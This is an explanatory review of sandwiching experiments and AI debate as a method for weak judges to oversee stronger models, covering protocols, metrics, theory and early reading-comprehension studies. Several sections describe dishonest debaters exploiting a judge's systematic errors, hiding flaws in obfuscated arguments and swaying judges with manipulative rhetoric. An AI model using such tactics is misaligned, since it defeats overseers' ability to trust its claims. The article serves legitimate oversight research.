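# Sandwiching experiments with debate: can a weaker judge learn from stronger models?

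## What a sandwiching experiment is and how debate is tested in one

A sandwiching experiment tests whether a supervisor can oversee an AI model that is better at the task than the supervisor is. The model sits between a supervisor who cannot do the task reliably and an expert who can. The supervisor works with the model under some method of oversight, and the researchers compare the result with the expert's answers. In debate, one such method, stronger models argue and the weaker supervisor, a person or a smaller AI model, acts as judge. AI judges have often gained little from the arguments. It is an open question whether this is due to the gap in ability between judge and debaters or to the judge's own ability to weigh arguments.

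Developers train today's models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's outputs and training steers the model towards outputs that score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that when people cannot tell a true answer from a false one, this training rewards answers that merely sound true. Scalable oversight is supervision that stays reliable when the model is more capable than its supervisor. Proposals for it are hard to test because nobody can check the supervisor's verdict on a question that no human can answer. Sandwiching experiments are designed to address this problem.

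Sandwiching tests an oversight method on questions that some humans can answer. Julian Michael explained why in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Nobody can yet check whether a method lifts experts to a superhuman level, but researchers can check whether it lifts non-experts to the level of experts. If it does, that is some evidence that experts could use the same method to oversee a model more capable than they are.

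### Cotra's proposal

The idea comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, whose main example is getting health advice from the language model GPT-3. A sick person might otherwise ask strangers on Reddit. GPT-3 had been trained on far more medical text than those strangers had read, but by default it continued a prompt as a random internet user might. Its answers could therefore be worse than the best it could give, and a user who knew little medicine could not tell how much worse.

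Cotra proposed finding a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, and then helping the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. In one version, expert software engineers train a model to write short functions, and the researchers then try to match that performance using a process that people who cannot code can carry out. In another, people fluent in only one language, with at most a dictionary for the other, try to train a translation model as well as bilingual people can. Cotra expected the less capable group to need help from models, and mentioned debate as one form that help might take.

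Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the recipe into an experimental design with three roles. The non-expert understands the task and acts in good faith but lacks some skill or knowledge the task requires. The model has most of that skill or knowledge but does not reliably apply it. The expert has everything needed to judge the work, also acts in good faith, and serves only as a reference for measuring the other two.

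The design depends on the expert taking no part until the scoring. One commenter on Cotra's post insisted that experts and their data stay completely out of the training process, and Cotra agreed that this was a major goal. Another commenter pointed out that, without this rule, anyone who wants expert medical advice from GPT-3 could train it on a large body of such advice. That might produce a useful product, but researchers would learn nothing about the situation the experiment imitates, in which no expert exists to write the training data.

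Bowman and colleagues describe the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and the experts then check whether it does. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. They want a method whose inner loop succeeds on the first attempt, because nobody could run the outer loop with a superhuman model.

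In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied the sandwiching design to people who ask an AI model to build a website but cannot specify or check the result. The model writes a requirements document, and the expert only scores how well it matches what the user had in mind. For most measurements, the researchers used AI models as both the user and the scorer. Debate experiments also commonly replace people with AI models, because this makes thousands of trials affordable.

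### A worked case: people with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues also ran a first experiment, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. An educated adult can answer its questions after reading the story carefully for 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers allowed only five minutes to make competent readers non-experts on the story.

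Ten paid participants took part, five on each set. Each answered 100 questions with help from a chat assistant and a different 100 without it. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters. Participants could question it however they liked and could restart the conversation when they suspected that it was defending an earlier mistake. The researchers dropped one participant from each group because these two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, better than the model's best result, so the model was not stronger than they were.

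| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, but worse than experts. They learned to trust the model on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, and many asked it separately whether each answer option was true or false.

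The experiment was looser than Cotra's proposal in several ways. Participants could only talk to the model and could not retrain it. An answer key replaced the experts. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which no supervisor of a superhuman model would. Although they could question the model, they sometimes accepted false claims that it made confidently. On the MMLU questions where the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the vote was right 81% of the time.

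Bowman and colleagues tested conversation rather than debate, but they listed debate among the techniques to try next. They thought it suited sandwiching experiments because a debater on the wrong side of a question has to make the best case for a falsehood, so even a normally honest model will behave like a capable and misleading one. Researchers can then use current models to study a danger they expect from future ones.

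### How a debate runs

The proposal to use debate for oversight dates from 2018 and rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the most common form, assigned-side debate, researchers take a question with two possible answers, one correct, and tell each debater which to defend. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used three rounds. The debaters received nearly identical instructions, and in each round they wrote up to 150 words each at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. After the third round, the judge read the whole transcript and picked an answer. AI judges tend to favour the debater in a certain position on the page, so Khan and colleagues had the judge decide every debate twice, with the order swapped the second time.

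In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the human judges took a more active part. The judge first stated a probability for each answer. The debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, after which the judge, first debater and second debater took turns until the judge ended the debate. The judge's score was the logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge therefore did best by reporting honest probabilities and stopping when another round would add less to the score than the penalty would subtract.

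Proposer-critic debate starts without prepared answers. In the version Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model, the proposer, solves the problem. A second model, the critic, reads the solution and commits to agreeing or disagreeing with it. Both models then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and the judge rules the solution correct or incorrect. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had earlier tried an intermediate form, "open debate", in which one debater chooses its answer and the opponent must argue the other side.

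In assigned-side debate, the judge can count on one debater defending the truth and the other defending a falsehood. A proposer and a critic may both be sincere, which is closer to how a developer would use a second model as a checker. But if the critic wrongly agrees with the proposer, the judge hears both models support the same mistake.

### What to compare debate with

A judge's score after a debate means little without a comparison, and the experiments use three.

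The unaided judge answers without hearing any argument. In an assigned-side experiment, this judge sees the question and the two options. In a proposer-critic experiment, the nearest equivalent is a judge who sees the problem and the proposed solution but no speeches. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ask the same judge for an answer before and after the debate instead of using a separate group. Either way, comparing the answers shows whether the judge does better with the debate than without it.

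Consultancy, introduced by Michael and colleagues, is debate without the opponent. A single model or person, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. A coin toss determines whether the consultant defends the right answer or the wrong one. In their version, the consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge reads the same amount either way. Comparing debate with consultancy therefore isolates what an opponent adds. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where one person evaluates one expert that may be misleading them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use has the same structure, since a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer hears from only one model.

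The expert ceiling is the score of a judge with no handicap. Khan and colleagues measured it by giving the judge the full text the debaters had read. When there is no such text, researchers use the known correct answers instead. The gap between the judge's score with debate and this ceiling measures how much of the problem debate left unsolved.

Beating consultancy is weaker evidence for debate than beating the unaided judge, because consultancy can make the judge less accurate. Many papers still lead with debate's advantage over consultancy. Suppose a judge would get 75% of questions right unaided. If the judge always believes a consultant who defends the wrong answer half the time, that falls to 50%. If the judge gets 70% right with debate, debate has beaten consultancy by 20 points, but the judge would still have done better with no help. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025)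 argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating consultancy amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task they tried, but wrote that strong evidence would require a clear win over the unaided judge.

One fix is open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would choose. Elasky and colleagues use this version so that the baseline isn't weakened by making the consultant argue for wrong answers. But when the consultant is usually right, this version makes the baseline too strong. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a method in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the model they tried chose the correct answer over 90% of the time. Measured by judge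 accuracy, this method would beat any oversight by a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight.

They propose to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. If the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 when the model argues for it, and the wrong answer 0.6 when the model argues for that, the advantage of arguing for the truth is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. In their small trial, with 100 questions and one weak AI judge, consultancy did worse than the unaided judge on this measure, and debate did best. Most debate studies still report judge accuracy or a closely related measure.

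The unaided judge can also be too easy to beat. If only the debaters have read a story, the unaided judge is close to guessing, and almost any honest quotation will help. Beating the unaided judge is strong evidence only when the judge and debaters see the same material.

### Two ways to make the judge weaker

An information gap exists when the debaters have read something that the judge has not. Michael and colleagues created one with science-fiction stories from QuALITY. The debaters read the whole story, while the judge saw only the question, the arguments and short quotations that software had verified as genuine. In one round the debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge helped the judge little. In 91% of debates, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer. A comment under Cotra's post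 had suggested this kind of shortcut in 2021, proposing to withhold relevant facts or time from people who could otherwise solve a task.

A capability gap exists when the judge and debaters see the same material but the debaters are better at solving the problem. One of the pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested worked on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Working alone, the debater model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of the puzzles, and the judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The judge could see every grid but needed help with the reasoning.

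The information gap is easy to create and repeat, and it makes clear who the expert is. But it cannot show whether debate improved the judge's reasoning or only supplied the missing passages. Kenton and colleagues argue that superhuman models will differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning and in many other abilities, so experiments should include gaps in those abilities. Such gaps are harder to measure. Elasky and colleagues compare how many problems each model solves alone. Carro and colleagues use general benchmark rankings to establish that their debater, Claude Opus 4.5, is stronger than their AI judges, and they acknowledge that this measure is limited.

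### How to score the result

Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that are right. It is a good measure for assigned-side debate because one of the two answers is always correct and a guessing judge scores 50%. In consultancy, researchers average accuracy over cases where the consultant defends the right answer and cases where it defends the wrong one.

Performance gap recovered puts the gain in proportion to the gain that was possible:

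(score with the method − baseline score) ÷ (ceiling score − baseline score)

Suppose a judge scores 60% unaided and 72% after a debate, and experts score 90%. Debate has closed 12 of the 30 points, or 40% of the gap. By the same calculation, conversation closed about 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY for the average participant in Bowman and colleagues' study.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, devised the measure for an experiment in which a strong model is trained on a weaker model's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the baseline as the weak model's own score and the ceiling as the strong model's score after training on true labels. A value of 0 means no improvement over the baseline, a value of 1 means the method reached the ceiling, and a negative value means the method scored below the baseline. *Improving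 Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) adds that the measure is invalid when the baseline exceeds the ceiling. It is also unstable when the two are close. With a baseline of 88% and a ceiling of 90%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the method's score changes the value by 0.5.

An Elo rating, familiar from chess, describes the debaters. Khan and colleagues let different debaters argue against each other, swap the sides so that neither profits from the easier answer, and count how often the judge sides with each. The ratings then follow from the formula

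win rate of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

so that a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of debates and a lead of 400 points to about 91%. The calculation needs no answer key, which makes it usable where nobody knows the truth. For the same reason a high rating shows only that a debater persuades this judge. A debater can earn one through judge exploitation, also called judge hacking, which means winning through the judge's errors and not by being right. Researchers therefore plot Elo against judge accuracy. If accuracy rises as debaters become more persuasive, persuasion is working in favour of the truth.

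Proposer-critic debate needs additional metrics because the share of correct answers is no longer fixed at one half. A strong proposer may be right most of the time, and a judge who accepts every answer will then score well. In the invented example below, the proposer has given 100 answers, 80 of them correct.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct (80) | 64 | 16 |
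| Answer is wrong (20) | 4 | 16 |

This judge is right in 64 + 16 = 80 cases, an accuracy of 80%. A judge who accepts all 100 answers without reading them is also 80% accurate, even though the first judge catches 16 of the 20 wrong answers and the second catches none.

Macro-F1 distinguishes the two judges. It uses a separate F1 score for each category of answer, correct and wrong. Precision is the share of the answers the judge put in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of the answers that belong there that the judge found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. For correct answers, the careful judge has a precision of 64/68 and a recall of 64/80, so the F1 is 0.86. For wrong answers, the precision is 16/32 and the recall is 16/20, so the F1 is 0.62. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.74, so the 20 wrong answers count as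 much as the 80 correct ones. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.89 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, an average of 0.44.

The Matthews correlation measures how closely verdicts and facts go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It multiplies the two kinds of right verdict, subtracts the product of the two kinds of error, and divides by the square root of the product of the table's four row and column totals:

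(64 × 16 − 4 × 16) ÷ √(68 × 32 × 80 × 20) ≈ 0.51

For the judge who accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. A judge who tosses a coin also averages about 0. Macro-F1 has no such fixed zero point. The coin-tosser would get about 0.45 in this example and a different score with another mix of right and wrong answers. Researchers dispute whether macro-F1 is the right metric for debate. Elasky and colleagues chose it because the share of correct answers varied between their tasks, and because a lone consultant tends to make the judge agree with the proposer. They are most concerned about wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while accepting a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded.

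## Theory: what debate requires of a weaker judge

The theoretical case for debate comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which argued that a judge can settle a question far beyond its own ability if two strong debaters narrow their disagreement to a part small enough for the judge to check. The debaters do most of the work, but the judge has to get that part right.

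### How a debate narrows a question

"AI safety via debate" introduces the idea with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or about Alaska in summer. A full answer would be a tree of every argument and every possible chain of replies, but the debate follows only one branch. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the end of that branch shows which answer the whole tree supports.

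Irving and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with counting primes. In a version with small numbers, Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many are below 50 and how many are from 50 to 99, and the two counts must add up to 26. If she gives 15 and 11, Bob contests the second count because he knows it should be 10. Alice then splits the range from 50 to 99 in the same way, and Bob again picks the half with the false count. After about seven rounds, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, for instance that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7 and rules against her.

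Alice makes the sub-claims, but Bob chooses which one to contest, so she cannot steer the debate away from her lie. Bob gains nothing by contesting a true count, because Alice can defend it down to the last number. The judge only has to add small figures and test one number. A debate over the number of primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

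### The result about PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, and theorists treat such algorithms as practical. A polynomial-time judge working alone can solve only the problems in the class P. If a model proposes a solution and the judge checks it, together they can solve the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Debate adds a second model that can reply. In a two-step debate, Alice moves first and wins if she has a move that convinces the judge whatever Bob answers. Each further round allows harder problems.

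Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes counting primes, perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps. In principle, then, the judge's weakness need not limit what debate can settle. They called this an analogy, since no real model can solve every problem in PSPACE and people are not algorithms.

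A single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true PSPACE claim. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* why this older theorem does not remove the need for a second debater. The theorem applies to calculations with a complete mathematical definition, but fails when some steps consult a "black box", such as a person's judgement of whether a contract clause is fair. With a second debater, the result holds for these calculations too.

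For debate between real models, Irving and colleagues rely on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They hope that, if this is true, debaters trained against each other will settle on honesty, because a liar will keep losing. They say only experiments can establish whether it is true in a given setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small test on images of handwritten digits. Two debater programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, to an image classifier that acted as judge. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose pixels that made a 4 look like a 9. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% when the dishonest debater could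 change its answer during the game. Naming the digit first helps because the honest debater then has only one false answer to rule out.

### What the judge must be able to do

The judge must settle the final step correctly, which can be hard even when the step is small. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to a single inference, but it still contains terms such as "free functor" and "left adjoint". A judge with some mathematical training might check the form of the inference without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

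The judge must also follow the structure of the debate. If Bob makes two points and Alice refutes one, Bob should lose, even if the other point was persuasive. In ordinary competitive debating, a speaker is penalized for leaving an argument unanswered. The strict rule lets one branch stand for the whole tree, but Irving and colleagues suspect that people will find it unnatural. It also needs adjusting when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence in it.

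The judge's prior beliefs cause another difficulty. A debate follows a single branch, which may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE result that above some threshold of judging ability, the strength of the debaters is practically the only limit, but they do not know whether people are above that threshold.

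### A model of an imperfect judge

A simple model shows how much depends on the judge. It is an invented illustration and comes from none of these papers. A proposer gives an answer that is right with probability p. A critic always names a flaw, whether or not there is one. The judge rejects a really flawed answer with probability q and a sound one with probability r. The verdict is right when the judge accepts a sound answer or rejects a flawed one, so

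accuracy = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)q

| Case | p | q | r | Accuracy | Accuracy if the judge accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning judge | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Easily swayed judge | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Discerning judge, more persuasive critic | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.795 | 0.70 |
| Discerning judge, stronger proposer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The easily swayed judge catches most of the flawed answers but also sides with the critic against about 40% of the sound ones. Because sound answers are more common, this judge would be right more often if it ignored the critic and accepted every answer.

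For a given p, better debaters can help only by changing q and r, and they may change both in the wrong direction. A more capable critic finds more real flaws, which raises q, but can also make an imaginary flaw more convincing, which raises r. In the third row, q rises by 0.1 and r by 0.15, and accuracy falls from 0.87 to 0.795. A more capable defender lowers r when the answer is sound and lowers q when it is flawed. Whether more skill on both sides helps overall depends on whether the judge can tell a good objection from a bad one.

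If the judge cannot tell them apart at all, q equals r and the verdict carries no information about the answer, however good the speeches are. The deliberation hypothesis is that something close to this happens in practice when the judge cannot check and weigh arguments for itself, so debate fails to help.

The last row shows that a stronger proposer makes the judge's task harder. Debate beats accepting everything only if q/r is greater than p/(1 − p). At p = 0.7, the judge must be more than about 2.3 times as likely to reject a flawed answer as a sound one. At p = 0.9, the judge must be more than 9 times as likely, and the discerning judge is only 8 times as likely. A judge who improves accuracy with today's model can therefore reduce it with a better one, even if the judge gets no worse.

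### Errors a debater can aim at

The numbers q and r are averages, but the result of a debate also depends on whether the judge's errors are random or systematic. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of the small claims on which a debate might end. If the errors are random, about 1% of debates end wrongly. If the judge is always wrong about the same claims, a dishonest debater can build an argument that ends on one of them, and the judge's accuracy on the other 99% gives no protection.

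*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) addresses this danger. According to Carro and colleagues, it shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and it argues on theoretical grounds that a jury of diverse judges could reduce the risk. If five jurors are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But the majority is still wrong 10% of the time if all the jurors share a bias and err on the same claims, however many jurors there are. Voudouris and colleagues also hold that a judge has to be reliable in the worst case, across all the claims a debater could steer towards. They leave open whether jurors should deliberate, how much weight a confident juror should get, and whether people and AI models should sit together. Carro and colleagues have begun to test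 these questions.

The digit experiment already contained a case of judge exploitation. The classifier's mistakes were spread fairly evenly across the digits when it saw random pixels, but in the debates the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because debaters could reveal only white pixels, which kept decisive evidence from the judge. For example, an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

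People also make errors that debaters can exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric in debates about detective stories shifted the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail even with a perfect judge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges. They fixed several problems by improving the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

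Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 sub-claims. One of them is false, but all are hard to check, and neither she nor Bob knows which one is false. Bob may be certain that the conclusion is wrong and that the argument therefore contains an error. The rules still require him to name the false sub-claim, and a guess succeeds 1 time in 100. If Alice splits that sub-claim in the same way, his chance falls to 1 in 10,000. The judge cannot take Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any sound argument with 100 difficult steps.

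Bob wins the debate about primes because he can count the primes in any range. He has this ability because the PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real models have limited power, and finding a hidden flaw can take exponentially more work than constructing the argument that contains it. In that case lying is easier than refuting a lie, and a better judge would not help. Strengthening both debaters equally would not help either if the liar can still produce flaws faster than the opponent can find them.

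### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

One remedy is to ban sub-claims that are hard to check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) have Alice write her whole argument as steps that a person could verify. Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can find a false step in polynomial time by working through the argument, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, so a rater checking a contract drafted by a model would need to look at the same number of sentences whether it ran to ten pages or a thousand.

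Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judgements that differ from person to person. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes a study as clearly flawed. Alice predicts that three quarters of people would agree that it is. If Bob disputes her figure, the protocol puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

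The theorem shows that the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the argument, but that number can still be large. It depends on K, which limits how much a small change in individual judgements can change the final result. Even if K is only 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million samples of human judgement for one disputed step, so this version is far from usable.

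The larger sacrifice is that a complete argument must exist in a form that people could check, and Alice must write all of it. For software, she would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims, but Bob now estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a sub-claim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she cannot find it herself, she cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong, and she loses. Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice.

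Honest arguments can lose under this rule too. A sound argument might need all of its 100 sub-claims to be true. If Bob gives each a 99% probability and treats them as independent, he will put the chance that all are true at only about 37%. Alice would have to prove that one of his estimates should have been 100%, and the difference may be too small to demonstrate. She therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds if the probabilities of its sub-claims change slightly. In code review, she could supply enough overlapping tests to be convincing together, even though any single test might mislead.

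The protocol rejects some true claims because they have no stable argument that Alice can find efficiently. In the terms of the simple model, it keeps q high by allowing a higher r. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety, since an honest Bob can still defeat false arguments when stability fails. An earlier version of their paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who are now coauthors found and fixed the error.

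This protocol's guarantee covers the average question but not every question, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both limits with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of catching a lie, without knowing where the lies are. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single false one would overturn it, and Bob's chance could be as low as 1 in 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses.

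Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ. When the conclusion is false, Bob can choose sub-claims so that he picks a false one with a probability of at least 1/ρ. For the 66 papers, ρ is about 4. If the debate splits claims three times in a row, one run catches the lie with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. Checking everything would mean examining 99³ claims, almost a million. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can consult without knowing how people reach their answers.

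Random sampling makes it more important that the judge is right about the final claims. Bob needs many runs to be confident of catching a lie, and every run can end in a human verdict. Suppose Alice is honest and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims at random. Over 64 runs, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection is about 96%. Asking several people about each claim would reduce these random errors but would not correct an error they all make.

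Chen and colleagues show that the opponent may be unnecessary when the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction of the individual judgements are wrong. A checker can then test a single model's work by verifying a small sample of those judgements. The number of checks depends on how many errors it would take to change the conclusion, and can be far smaller than the total number of judgements.

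*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. It represents a calculation as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one output that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, that comes to log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

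For any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the judge provably needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's size. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, so it doesn't show how reliably a person would read those bits. A single misread bit can reverse the verdict, and the judge reads nothing else that might correct the error.

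### Conditions that experiments cannot guarantee

All these theorems assume debaters who play well enough to find the winning reply. Most experiments only instruct existing models to argue, and those models may miss that reply. Training might bring models closer to optimal play, but *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that small models trained on prover-estimator debate did not settle on honest strategies.

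Debate also requires debaters of equal ability, since a much stronger liar may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Researchers usually use two copies of one model, which makes the debaters equal in general ability but does not make their tasks equally hard. On a given question, the debater defending the false answer may have a convincing story, while neither copy can prove the true answer.

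The theorems also assume that one debater is truthful, which proposer-critic debate cannot ensure. In any form of debate, researchers can count the judge's errors on questions with known answers, but they cannot establish that the judge will be right about whatever claim a better debater might choose to end on.

Debates in most experiments also lack the structure that makes the judge's task small. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the judge read up to 900 words of free argument, and no rule required the debaters to split a claim or stick to one sub-claim. The judge had to decide which points mattered, whether each reply answered them, and what to believe overall. The theoretical protocols are designed to spare a weak judge this work. A judge who fails at it might still be able to settle one narrow claim at the end of a structured debate. The theorems also don't guarantee that unstructured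 debate will help.

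## Experiments in which only the debaters have read the text

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tested free-form debate mainly on one set of reading-comprehension questions, QuALITY. The debaters could read the story behind each question, while the judge could read little or none of it. In the first two studies, arguments did not help human judges. In later studies, the judge saw none of the story, and debate could help both human and AI judges. Newer models have since replaced all the AI models used.

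### The questions and the hidden story

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) set out to test whether language models could understand long documents. They hired 22 writers, most of them with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a whole text and wrote ten questions about it, with four possible answers each. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. The rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction.

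Two groups of people then checked every question. Five people had 45 seconds each, enough to skim the text or search it for a keyword. Three or five others read the whole text with no time limit. A question counts as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong and the careful readers agreed on the right answer. About half of the 6,737 questions are hard. Pang and colleagues also gave a sample of questions to new readers with no time limit, and the majority answer was right for 89.1% of the hard questions in the sample.

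The careful readers also named the most tempting wrong answer to each question. Debate researchers can pair it with the right answer, so that each debater has a plausible answer to defend. In the studies that hid the story from the judge, software marked a debater's quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

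### Short arguments for hurried readers

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether one argument for each answer would help people who had too little time to read the story. They hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotations. Each time a judge chose their answer, the writers earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

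The 194 judges, recruited online, could still see the full story for 90 seconds and could click on a quotation to jump to its place in the text. In one condition they had only the text, in another they also had the writers' quotations, and in a third they had the text, the quotations and the arguments.

The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had misled hurried readers and that careful readers had found most tempting. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the text alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

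Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments might have failed because the writers worked independently, so neither argument exposed the flaws in the other. Judges' distrust may also have contributed. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Time pressure is a less likely cause, since giving judges 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference in a pilot.

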